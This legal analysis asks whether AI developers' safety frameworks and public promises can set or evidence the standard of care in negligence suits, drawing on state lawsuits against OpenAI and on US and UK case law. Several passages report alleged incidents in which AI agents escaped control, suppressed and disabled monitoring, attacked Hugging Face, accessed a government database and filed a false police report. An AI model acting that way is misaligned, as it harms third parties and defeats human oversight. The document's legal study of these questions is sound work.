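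According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. For notice, the dates matter more than the total. An escape in May could show that OpenAI should have expected the one in July, but an escape in September could show notice only in a case about later harm. The incidents may also have differed greatly in seriousness. The gap between 80 and 27 mainly supports the accusation that OpenAI misled the public. It adds little to the case for foreseeability, because OpenAI knew about the incidents whether or not it disclosed them.

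The allegation most relevant to safety frameworks is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. In the introduction to its complaint, the state contrasts this conduct with OpenAI's public statements that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, or isolated environments, strong enough to hold them, but it does not identify the internal policies. To prove that OpenAI departed from a policy, the state would have to produce the policy and show which part OpenAI broke. Even then, courts differ over how much such a departure proves.

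The state also relies on later OpenAI publications, two of which Boone (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither publication can show by itself what OpenAI knew in July. They are more useful for the state's request that a judge order OpenAI to change its practices, since that request depends on the danger continuing. They could also prove notice in a suit over a later attack in which the monitoring failed in the same way.

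The hearsay rule could limit the state's use of another quotation, in which current and former OpenAI employees warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. California's courts are stricter about such statements than federal courts, and generally treat an employee's words as the company's only if the company authorised that employee to speak for it. The state might therefore be unable to use the warning as proof that the danger was real. It could still use the statement to show that OpenAI had been warned, if it proved that the company knew of the statement at the time.

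### What California would have to prove

California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. It has not sued for negligence. It is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A judge would probably decide these claims without a jury.

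Under the Unfair Competition Law, a promise in OpenAI's documents that is likely to deceive the public can itself be the violation, and the state does not have to prove that anyone relied on it. In a negligence case, the same promise is only evidence of how careful the company should have been. A ruling that OpenAI misled people about its sandboxes would not establish that it built them negligently, and the company could have been negligent in building them even if it misled no one.

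The public nuisance claim raises the question of notice more directly. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and it required proof that they knew of the hazard at the time. If a court applied the same requirement to OpenAI, the company's reports and warnings would be central evidence. However, ConAgra concerned the promotion of a product, while the attack on Hugging Face came from an experiment.

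OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. The comparison with other labs would be a limited defence to negligence. It could help OpenAI show that its precautions were customary, but a reasonable developer would expect a danger that every major lab has identified. In a negligence suit over the July attack, the rule on later remedial measures would probably keep the plaintiff from using the new safeguards to prove fault.

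The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. Boone quotes Pusateri as saying that the company has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general and will continue to. The state began a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, which the California Attorney General announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to the Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Most of it is still allegation, and the court does not appear to have ruled on any of it by early December.

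If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence on these facts, some parts of its claim would be easier to prove than in a case of misuse. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so OpenAI could not argue that it had no duty to control a stranger, and no one would have to estimate how much the model had helped an attacker. Damage would be harder to prove, because Hugging Face found that the agents had reached only a few customers' data, and its other losses, such as the cost of investigating, might be purely financial. These facts would be a good test of notice and breach, but would leave open how a court would handle a suit over a terrorist's use of a model to kill people.

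The attack may also have put other developers on notice. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before California's, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies under the same state law. They allege that after July several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar losses of control. Their examples include unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these allegations are accurate, a developer whose agents escaped in 2027 would have trouble arguing that the escape was unforeseeable, whatever it had written in its own system cards.

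### Florida's negligence claims

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit's legal claims are closer to this report's subject, but its facts are further from it. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: two for negligence, four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

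The harms in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) are terrible, but they are not the kind of catastrophe that safety frameworks address. One is a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. The state alleges that ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions about his weapon, when the student union was busy, and what makes a shooting national news. It also describes a teenager who died by suicide and another who died after taking a drug combination that ChatGPT had allegedly told him was safe.

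Florida's evidence of notice also differs from California's. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe "despite knowing the danger", and it mainly cites outside studies, news reports and other people's lawsuits to show that danger. One study found that researchers posing as teenagers could get detailed plans for drug use or self-injury after a brief warning. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also accuses OpenAI and Altman of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

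A company's knowledge is easier to dispute when the evidence for it comes from outsiders. OpenAI could deny having read a study, or say that it found the method unconvincing. A company will find it harder to distance itself from a test that it designed, ran and published under its own name. Florida comes closest to assuming knowledge when it discusses children under 13. It argues that OpenAI must have known they used ChatGPT because the press had reported it so widely. A record of what OpenAI's staff had seen would be stronger evidence than press coverage.

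OpenAI's assurances matter in Florida's case mostly because the state says they were untrue. Florida quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its messages telling parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers. To win its deceptive-practices claims, the state would need to show that such statements were misleading. To prove negligence, it would need to show that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently, such as by checking users' ages, and that this would have prevented an injury. The gunman's crime would make causation harder to prove for the Florida State shooting, over which a victim's widow has also filed a separate federal lawsuit.

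By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to Boone. The Florida court, like the California court, does not appear to have ruled on whether the state's allegations are true or legally sufficient. A ruling on the negligence claims could be informative even though nobody built a weapon, because the court might have to decide whether a general warning about a model is enough to make one user's crime foreseeable.

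### Whether voluntary standards already have legal force

The states argue mainly from OpenAI's conduct and statements. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that includes standards written by others. It argues that "voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through existing tort law", and that a developer can therefore be liable for ignoring a standard that no statute requires it to follow.

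Their main example comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which suggests that developers have a plan to halt work on a system that "poses unacceptable negative risk". Kierans and colleagues argue that courts look at what was reasonable rather than merely what was common, as in the tugboat case, and that NIST's advice is a good guide because the agency is respected and consults widely. The leading developers have acknowledged the risks and can afford the precautions. They also made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 that mentioned the NIST framework. The paper concludes that a developer with no plan to halt would breach its duty of care and be liable for the damage that followed.

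The argument has several gaps. NIST tells organisations to apply the framework's functions "as best suits their needs", which leaves a developer room to choose another precaution. The White House commitments, as the paper quotes them, name the framework only as an example of a way to develop and share standards, but the paper later says the companies committed to follow NIST standards, which is a much stronger claim. *The T.J. Hooper* also does not make any particular document the measure of reasonable care.

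Causation is another obstacle. A missing plan to halt matters only if a careful developer would have had one and used it in time to prevent the injury. The paper's allegation that many developers had no such plan rests on a 2024 assessment and is partly out of date. OpenAI later paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra because of its framework, until its protections were in place.

Kierans and colleagues take a more modest position in their replies to objections. They accept that voluntary standards are "not automatically binding" but say that courts use them as evidence of reasonable practice, especially where a company has publicly committed to them. That fairly describes the general law. On this reading, the NIST profile and a developer's own framework could support each other. If both called for a plan to halt, a jury could find it harder to see the developer's promise as eccentric or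 unusually generous.

Kierans and colleagues make a more original argument that care has to begin before release, because a powerful model can be dangerous while its developer is still training and testing it. They therefore want developers to document what they discover throughout that process. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well. A system card for a finished model with its safeguards on may contain little about an earlier experiment run with them off. A plaintiff might need internal test logs or policies on experimental models to prove that the developer had notice of that danger.

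The paper suggests that this evidence could also help defendants. It cites research on the nuclear industry by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability exposure. A developer that identified a danger, chose a sensible precaution and kept to it could use the same documents to show that it took reasonable care.

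### Whether a promise creates a duty of its own

If a court held that developers have no general duty to protect strangers from criminals who misuse their models, a plaintiff could turn to the rule on voluntary undertakings. The usual illustration is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a barge ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The US Supreme Court reasoned that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it did and led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

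Section 324A of the second Restatement extends this idea to third parties. It covers someone who undertakes to provide a service to another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. When carelessness in the service causes that person physical harm, the provider is liable if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the recipient of the service owed to the victim, or if the harm resulted from the recipient's or the victim's reliance on the undertaking.

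Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have relied on a safety framework. People exposed to a pathogen on a train are unlikely to have read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and they could have done little differently if they had. Customers could show reliance more easily because they can point to specific decisions, such as a hospital's decision to stop running its own security checks because a developer had promised to monitor its AI agents. A patient injured when the hospital's systems failed might then be able to cite the hospital's reliance in a suit against the developer.

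A plaintiff who cannot prove reliance may try to prove increased risk, but courts can define increased risk narrowly. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man injured in a crash sued companies involved in a delayed project to install traffic signals at the intersection. California's highest court rejected the claim because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous. By the same reasoning, a developer that announced a filter and never built it could argue that the public was no worse off than without the announcement.

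AI developers may not be able to use that reasoning when they created the danger themselves. The companies in *Paz* had not made the intersection dangerous, whereas a developer decides whether to release its model. Anthropic has written that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. If it had released the model because of a safeguard that did not work, a plaintiff could compare the result with keeping the model private, and by that comparison the risk would have increased. But a court that accepted this comparison might not need to rely on the developer's promise, because releasing a dangerous model without adequate protection could breach the ordinary duty of care.

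*In re Syngenta* (2017) shows that an ordinary negligence claim can survive when a voluntary-undertaking claim fails. Syngenta had sold genetically modified corn seed in the United States before China approved the crop for import. China began rejecting American shipments in 2013, and farmers who had not planted the seed sued over the fall in corn prices. They pointed, among other things, to Syngenta's public assurances and to industry policies on responsible launches. The federal court in Kansas rejected their claim that Syngenta had voluntarily undertaken a duty to them, but it let them pursue ordinary negligence. A jury awarded Kansas farmers almost $218 million.

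After this case, AI developers cannot safely rely on having made no binding promise. A company that describes how it will run its own business has not clearly agreed to perform a service for anyone else, so the undertaking theory may fail at the start. But the company can still owe a duty because of what it sells and when, and its assurances may then help a jury decide whether it was careful.

A safeguard that a developer operates is closer to the lighthouse than an announcement of principles is. If customers knew that a monitor was running and arranged their own security around it, the developer could be liable for switching it off without telling them. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI may raise a related problem. According to The Straits Times, the province alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting.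 A company that reviews conversations for threats has not necessarily undertaken to tell the police what it finds, so a court would have to examine what the company did and what it said it would do.

The most helpful authority for plaintiffs is an English case, *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), in which about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a local copper mining company and its London-based parent, Vedanta, over pollution from the mine. The UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the villagers had an arguable case against Vedanta. Vedanta had published material describing how it set environmental standards for the whole group and implemented them through training, monitoring and enforcement. Lord Briggs wrote that a parent might incur responsibility by publicly claiming to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it did not do so. Its failure to act could be "the abdication of a responsibility which it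 has publicly undertaken".

This goes further than most American authority, because Lord Briggs did not require the villagers to have read the published material. A plaintiff could compare that material to a developer's claim that it monitors every use of its most dangerous models. But the court decided only that the claim could proceed, and the parties settled in 2021 before trial. The published statements were also about control over a subsidiary, which is different from control over millions of customers.

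*Vedanta* would be more directly relevant if plaintiffs tried to hold a developer's parent organisation responsible. Florida's attorney general describes the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, as responsible for the group's safety mission and for publishing the "Model Specifications" that set requirements for its AI products. Doe's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco by a resident using the name Jane Doe, says much the same and adds that the foundation established OpenAI's "risk-management framework". Florida uses the point to argue that its courts have jurisdiction over the foundation, while Doe includes it in her description of the defendants. Either plaintiff would have to prove more to establish that the foundation owed a duty to the people who were hurt, for example that it controlled the safety decisions at issue or had publicly claimed to.

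## The case that the documents are evidence but do not set the standard

Most US courts let a jury hear about a company's own safety rules but leave the jury to decide what reasonable care required. Evidence that a company broke its own rule can therefore support a negligence claim, but does not prove negligence by itself. An AI developer's lawyers would probably make this argument if a plaintiff claimed that the developer's safety framework set the standard of care. The leading decisions concern shops, schools, police cars and building sites, so a court would have to apply them to AI by analogy.

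### The store manual in *Wal-Mart v. Wright*

The Indiana Supreme Court gave the clearest explanation in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002). Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart. Wal-Mart's written instructions to employees, which the lawyers assembled as a "Store Manual", told them to clean up spills immediately, put out safety cones and guard a spill until it dried. Both sides agreed that the jury could see the manual, but they disagreed about whether it covered the garden area. The manager of that area testified that it applied only inside the store, but a former general manager said that staff should use it as a guide for anything hazardous.

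At Wright's request, the trial judge gave the jury a two-paragraph instruction. The first paragraph allowed jurors to consider violations of the manual along with the other evidence. In the second, the judge told them that those violations helped to show what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary, or reasonable, care. The jury found Wright 30% at fault and reduced her damages from $600,000 to $420,000. Wal-Mart challenged the second paragraph on appeal, and the state's highest court unanimously ordered a new trial.

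The court found two mistakes in that paragraph. The first was the assumption that Wal-Mart's rules reflected its own view of ordinary care. The company might instead have written them to look clean and neat to customers, to keep spills off its merchandise, or to be more careful than the law requires. The second was treating Wal-Mart's view as relevant, although the standard of care is objective. "This door swings both ways," Justice Boehm wrote. A company's sincere belief that its conduct was reasonable is no defence if the conduct was unreasonable, as with the owner of the burning hay in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. Likewise, a company's belief that it should do more than reasonable care requires does not legally bind it to do so.

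Wright's lawyer relied heavily on the manual, which may have helped win the verdict but also made the faulty jury instruction too important for the court to excuse. The lawyer asked a prospective juror how she would feel about breaking her own employer's rules, offered the manual as evidence of reasonable care in the opening statement, and told jurors at the end that Wal-Mart "didn't follow its own rules". The court might have overlooked the error if the manual had been a minor exhibit.

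Wal-Mart had not disputed that the manual was admissible or appealed against the first paragraph of the instruction, so an Indiana plaintiff can still show jurors a company's manual and argue that any careful shop would have followed it. The jury is free to agree, but the judge must not tell jurors that the manual shows what the company regarded as ordinary care. The court thought this would encourage companies to follow best practices "without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm".

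### Wigmore's caution and the Florida cases

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a standard American treatise on evidence, drew the same distinction. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal relied on him in *Steinberg v. Lomenick* (1988), a case about a boy who fell at school. His parents said the playground supervisor should have stopped him from climbing a tree, while the school said he had fallen from a climbing rope. The school's written "Rules for Staff" required supervisors to keep every child in view at all times. The parents asked the trial judge to tell jurors that breaking one of these rules was evidence of negligence, though not conclusive. They had taken the wording from Florida's standard instruction on traffic regulations. The judge refused, and the jury found for the school.

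The appeal court agreed with the judge. Wigmore had warned that treating a defendant's own practice as the legal standard "would be to abandon the standard set by the substantive law". He proposed admitting the practice with an express caution that it was only evidence. The court reasoned that jurors must first decide whether the staff rule represents reasonable care. Breaking the rule can show negligence only if they decide that it does. The parents' proposed jury instruction would have skipped that first decision. The court called constant supervision an "unquestionably desirable" goal, but the school had set that goal for itself, and no statute, regulation or industry-wide standard required it.

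Other Florida courts have applied this reasoning strictly. The Florida Fifth District Court of Appeal's *Discount Tire Co. v. Bradford* (2023) arose from a single-vehicle crash that killed Tammy Bradford's husband and child. Burns (2023) explains in *Policies Alone Fall Short* that the shop's employees had allowed tyres more than ten years old, which Bradford had supplied, to go back on the vehicle, against company policy. Neither side's experts identified an industry standard, regulation or statute that the shop had broken. The trial judge ruled for Discount Tire without letting the jury decide, but later accepted Bradford's argument that breaking an internal rule is evidence of both the standard of care and its breach, and ordered a new trial. The appeal court reinstated the first ruling because a company's policy could not establish the standard by itself.

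"Some evidence" may therefore not be enough to get a case to a jury. Bradford might have done better with an expert who testified that careful tyre shops refuse tyres of that age. Burns, who defends companies in such suits, lists similar decisions from Florida's other appeal courts. In one, a case against K-Mart, the court wrote that the standard of care is "set by the community, rather than by a corporation's internal policy".

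According to CLM's *No Duty Owed to Patrons When Shoplifters Steal*, the Fifth District later followed *Discount Tire* in a case against Wal-Mart. The court said that internal policies tend to go "far beyond what is merely reasonably foreseeable" and are not by themselves evidence of a legal duty. Judge Makar dissented at length, relying on the general duty of businesses to protect customers from foreseeable harm. If the court hearing Florida's suit against OpenAI follows these decisions, the state will need evidence of what a careful developer would have done, in addition to OpenAI's own documents.

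Some courts would keep certain internal rules from the jury altogether. In *Yarborough v. City of Springfield* (2016), the mother of Eric Jones, who had drowned at a public beach, accused the city of wilful and wanton conduct, which is worse than ordinary negligence. A city official had written that a lifeguard must be on duty in any area that swimmers were using. State regulations required only one lifeguard for every 100 swimmers, which the official considered "too lax". Jones's mother won at trial, but the Illinois Appellate Court reversed the verdict because the judge should not have admitted a policy that did not show a breach of duty. The order is unpublished, so lawyers can cite it as precedent only in limited circumstances. New York more firmly bars the use of a company's breach of its own rule as evidence of negligence when that rule demands more than reasonable care.

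### Courts that give company rules more weight

California has long given an employer's safety rules a larger role. *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1968, arose from a collision at an intersection between Arthur Dillenbeck's car and that of a police officer answering a call about a suspected bank robbery. Dillenbeck died two days later. Several witnesses said Dillenbeck had a green light and the officer a red one. Some put the officer's speed at 40 to 60 miles per hour, while he said it was 30. The police department's training bulletins advised officers to slow to about 15 when crossing a blind intersection against a signal. The trial judge did not let the bulletins go to the jury, which found for the city by ten votes to two.

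The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment. Justice Tobriner wrote that an employer's safety rules represent "an informed judgment as to the feasibility of certain precautions". The employer knows its own work and has considered how much safety it can achieve without defeating the purpose of that work. Its rules therefore help jurors, who would otherwise have little more than the words "due care" to guide them.

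The city could still argue that a rule was overly cautious, or that a sensible rule did not fit the emergency at hand. As an example of excessive caution, the court described a bulletin telling officers to assume that all other motorists were partially deaf, inattentive and likely to become confused on hearing a siren. The court required only that a rule be specific enough to show how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency. A rule can meet this test while leaving employees some discretion, but not if it merely tells them to be careful.

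Two justices dissented, arguing that the bulletins were lectures on emergency driving rather than rules, and that the majority had taken a few short sentences out of context. A developer could raise the same objection if a plaintiff quoted single sentences from a long safety framework.

*Dillenbeck* is harder to reconcile with the Indiana and Florida decisions than their shared holding, that a jury may see a company's rules, suggests. The California court treated a safety rule as the employer's implied admission that due care requires what the rule prescribes, which is close to the assumption the Indiana court later rejected. It also held that an employee's failure to follow a safety rule is evidence of carelessness whatever the rule contains, since a careful employee does not ignore explicit instructions. Under *Steinberg*, the same failure proves nothing until the jury accepts the rule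 as the standard. The California reasoning is most persuasive when an individual disobeys an order, and would apply less naturally to a company whose managers decided to abandon a policy.

Whether or not the bulletins set the standard, they could also help show what the officer knew. They told officers that a siren is about two-thirds less audible around a corner than straight ahead, and that closed car windows muffle it further. The court said that if the officer knew this, jurors should compare his conduct with that of a reasonable person who also knew it.

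For a time California went further with government rules. In *Peterson v. City of Long Beach* (1979), the Supreme Court of California treated a police manual as a regulation, so breaching it raised a presumption of negligence. Section 669.1 of the state's Evidence Code now limits that presumption to rules that a public body has formally adopted as law. The Ninth Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, applied the section to a sheriff's policy on housing inmates, which the plaintiffs had linked to an inmate's death. But the section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, expressly leaves other law on the admissibility of policies and manuals unchanged, so plaintiffs can still use *Dillenbeck* to put a company's rules before a jury.

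*Peal ex rel. Peal v. Smith* (1994), a North Carolina Court of Appeals decision, helps plaintiffs more. In October 1986, workers on a bridge project drank beer in their employer's parking lot at the end of the workday. Supervisors knew about these gatherings, and at least one joined in. One of the workers then drove across the centre line into an oncoming car, killing a man and leaving his 21-year-old daughter, Regina Peal, with permanent brain damage. The company's handbook barred anyone under the influence of alcohol from the work site. A jury awarded Peal $2.25 million.

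The appeal court upheld the award. It agreed that having an alcohol policy did not, by itself, make the company liable. But an employer already has a duty, in some circumstances, to control off-duty employees on its premises, and that duty and the written policy together "established a standard of conduct" that the company could breach. The court also approved an instruction that adopting a safety policy is "at least some evidence that a reasonably prudent person would follow" it. The Florida judge in *Steinberg* had refused to give jurors a similar instruction.

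Two facts made the policy in *Peal* unusually persuasive. Supervisors testified that the company had adopted it partly to prevent accidents between its workers and the public, so it could not easily say, as Wal-Mart could, that the rule served some other purpose. The supervisors also knew workers regularly broke it. The court added that the company's tolerance of the drinking might have been some evidence of negligence even without a written policy. A plaintiff in an AI case would benefit from similar proof that the developer meant a safeguard to protect outsiders and knew its staff were ignoring it.

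### What a survey of technology cases found

Hurwitz and Lu looked for patterns of this kind in lawsuits about technology. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for the names of standards bodies and for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability". They checked the results by hand and kept 107 cases that discussed in substance how a standard affected the decision. They described the sample as neither comprehensive nor suitable for econometric analysis. It can show the kinds of reasoning judges use, but not how often companies win.

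The survey's listed search terms concern industry and technical standards rather than company manuals, and its section on internal policies discusses only three cases. It is therefore better evidence about documents that standards bodies write than about those that companies write for themselves.

Hurwitz and Lu disclose that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of both the survey and the chapter on AI from their case summaries and outlines, and that they asked it to find further patterns. At one point they told it that it had made at least one incorrect citation and asked it to find an example. Some errors seem to remain. One footnote cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which appears to combine two cases that the article cites separately elsewhere. The survey's general conclusions nevertheless fit the opinions in *Wright*, *Steinberg* and *Dillenbeck*.

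The survey sorts the cases by what each party wanted to prove with a standard. The table summarises how courts in the sample tended to respond.

| What the party wanted to prove | How courts tended to respond |
|---|---|
| That the defendant owed a duty | Cautiously, unless a law had adopted the standard |
| That the defendant was careless or its product defective | They treated the standard as relevant but not decisive; this was the most common use |
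| That a precaution was feasible | They sometimes accepted even a standard published after the product was made |
| That the defendant had notice | They doubted that a later standard could prove earlier knowledge |
| That the user caused the accident | They asked whether the standard applied to users at all |
| That the company misrepresented its product | They compared its claims of compliance with what it had done |
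| That punitive damages were or were not justified | They often counted compliance as evidence against conscious disregard |

A document's value as evidence depends on what it is offered to prove. A standard published in 2027 might help show that a safeguard was technically possible in 2026 but prove little about what a developer knew then. If a plaintiff's lawyer offers a document without saying what it is meant to prove, the judge may exclude it.

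Across the sample, compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Most of the exceptions came from legislation, such as statutes that presume a product safe if it meets a federal standard. Courts disagree about whether to admit evidence of compliance in strict product liability cases, which concern the condition of the product rather than the care its maker took. Some exclude it because it would draw the jury's attention back to the maker's conduct.

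Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to matter first as evidence and only later, if at all, as rules that define a developer's duty. Courts give weight to industry custom largely because it reflects long experience, but AI standards are appearing before the industry has much experience of accidents. Hurwitz and Lu therefore doubt that courts will soon treat compliance as a safe harbour from liability. They expect lawyers to use the standards to support expert testimony, to show that a precaution was feasible, and to assess a company's warnings and internal controls.

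Hurwitz and Lu group system cards with reports by testers who deliberately attack a model. They call both "quasi-standard forms" of technical testing, less mature than the documents that standards bodies agree on. They report that courts in product cases are more comfortable with a standard that looks like settled engineering practice than with one that looks like advocacy. A court might therefore give a system card little weight as a measure of good testing, but that would not make the card worse evidence of what the developer had found in its own tests.

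A safety framework fits better among the governance and operating procedures that the authors discuss separately. They point out that when few outside engineering norms exist, a company's documented procedures may be the most concrete standard a court has. A framework could therefore influence jurors more than its formal status suggests, particularly if neither side can offer a respected alternative.

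Expert witnesses would then have considerable influence. Judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and Hurwitz and Lu found that disputes about standards often take place at that stage. An expert who explains why a careful developer would have used a promised filter, and how it would have worked on the day of the attack, gives the jury a reason to adopt the promise as the standard. If the expert only reads out the promise, the plaintiff is in much the same position as Tammy Bradford.

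### Whether "some evidence" is too vague

Under a rule that a document is "some evidence," neither side can easily predict who will win. Two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same framework and the same broken promise, and both verdicts could survive an appeal. The developer cannot tell in advance how much it might owe for breaking a promise, and the victim cannot tell whether a broken promise is worth suing over. Car manufacturers can learn from many earlier verdicts, but AI developers may have no such record because catastrophes are rare.

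Defenders of the rule can reply that most of this uncertainty comes from negligence law itself, which leaves juries to decide what was reasonable. Excluding the documents would give jurors less guidance, as the court recognised in *Dillenbeck*. Making them binding would produce clearer results, but it would let each company set its own legal standard, and the company that promised least would face the least risk of liability.

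The decisions are also more predictable than the phrase "some evidence" suggests. In Florida, a plaintiff who can prove only that a company broke its own policy will probably lose. In North Carolina, a plaintiff who can also show an existing duty and a policy meant to protect the public has a good chance of reaching a jury. Lawyers can use such differences to value a claim or decide which experts to hire. Outcomes are hardest to predict when qualified experts disagree about whether reasonable care required a promised safeguard, and after a catastrophe a jury's answer to that question could decide billions of dollars in damages.

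## The case that a company's caution should not be used against it

If a jury can use a developer's documents against it, the developer can lower its legal risk by writing less down. Suppose two developers sell models that are equally dangerous without safeguards. The first promises a filter that goes beyond reasonable care, and the filter works on 99 days out of 100. The second promises nothing and has no filter. On the hundredth day, criminals use both models in attacks. If the jury treats the promise as the standard of care, only the first developer has to pay, although its model was safer on the other 99 days. Its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less.

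The same reasoning applies to research. If a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a weapon and finds that it can, a plaintiff can use the result to prove notice and seek punitive damages, while a rival that ran no test can say it did not know. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which bars using later safety measures to prove fault, rests on a similar argument. If fear of a lawsuit can deter a company from making repairs after an accident, it might also deter the company from inspecting for hazards beforehand.

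The argument is stronger for promises than for research. A plaintiff who cannot show the jury a promise can still call an expert to explain why a careful developer would have used the filter. But the developer's own study may be the only proof that it knew of the danger, and negligence law deliberately holds people who know more to a higher standard. New York's courts make roughly this distinction.

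### Rules stricter than reasonable care in New York

In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court considered guidelines directing staff to escort ticket holders to their seats with flashlights when the house lights were low. It held that the guidelines went beyond ordinary care and could not be a basis for liability.

The Appellate Division, First Department, a lower appeal court, applied this rule to a cinema the next year in *Branham v Loews Orpheum Cinemas, Inc* (2006). Lottie Branham was returning to her seat in the dark when she tripped over a boy sitting in the aisle and broke her arm. She had to show that Loews knew about the boy or that he had been there long enough for its staff to find him. Loews's policy was to send an employee down the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes. The trial judge thought that this policy, together with a friend's statement that the boy had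 been there for at least half an hour, entitled Branham to a trial.

The appeal court dismissed Branham's case by four votes to one. It accepted that a company's internal rules may be evidence of reasonable care, but held that a judge must exclude them if they demand more than the law does. It thought that a rule requiring regular aisle checks demanded more. It also disregarded the friend's statement, because Branham had testified that she was away for only seven or eight minutes and had seen nobody in the aisle when she left. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in *Branham v. Loews Orpheum Cinemas, Inc* (2007).

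Appeal courts can also overturn verdicts under this rule. New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in Evidence Internal Rules Which Imposed a Higher Standard of Care* (2016) describes a case against New York's transit authority in which the trial judge let the jury hear internal rules that were stricter than the common law. The appeal court ordered a new trial on liability, partly because of this error, and added that the plaintiff's expert had made the error more harmful by reading the rules aloud.

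To apply the rule, a judge has to decide what reasonable care requires before deciding whether the company's internal rule goes further. That may be easy in a case against a cinema, since judges know roughly what cinemas do. It would be much harder if an AI developer wanted to keep its safety framework from the jury. The judge would have little industry custom to compare the framework with, and under Learned Hand's formula, reasonable care might require even a very expensive filter. A judge who was unsure could leave the question to the jury, which would then see the framework.

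Florida does not go as far as New York. In *Discount Tire*, the Florida Fifth District Court of Appeal accepted that a jury may consider a company's policy, although the policy was not enough by itself. The plaintiff's expert had shown that some tyre and vehicle makers warned against using old tyres, with limits as low as six years, and the tyre that failed was fourteen years old. But those were the standards of two other industries, and the only tyre retailers he could name with such a policy were Discount Tire and his own shop. A similar dispute could arise over which companies a court should compare an AI developer with, because a safeguard that every leading developer uses might look extraordinary among software companies in general.

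Two defence lawyers, Marissa Ronk and Kaleb Gregory, interpret *Discount Tire* more broadly in an article for Bloomberg Law. They write that the court protected the company's efforts to exceed industry standards, "signaling that good deeds wouldn't be punished". In the opinion, the court relies on earlier Florida decisions about what creates a duty. It does not argue that good deeds should go unpunished, or discuss how companies would react to a different result. Ronk and Gregory also report that some courts have feared companies would stop adopting voluntary safety policies altogether. A court can adopt that prediction without any evidence that companies behave this way.

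### Notice as a limit on the rule

Justice McGuire, who dissented in *Branham*, agreed that the aisle checks could not define Loews's duty but thought they could help show what its staff had seen. He imagined a cinema whose policy was to check its aisles once a day, at 6:45 p.m. If a customer tripped at 6:46 over a child who had been sitting there for five minutes, the policy would suggest that an employee had just seen the child. That would be true whether one check a day was more or less than the law required.

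The majority answered that his examples assumed facts Branham had not proved. Nobody had shown that an employee checked the aisle that day, or when the boy sat down. The majority therefore left open the possibility that a strict policy could help prove actual knowledge in a case with better evidence. It objected more firmly to the trial judge using the policy to help decide how soon Loews should have found the boy. What a company should have known depends partly on how carefully it should have looked, so the policy would have indirectly influenced the standard of care.

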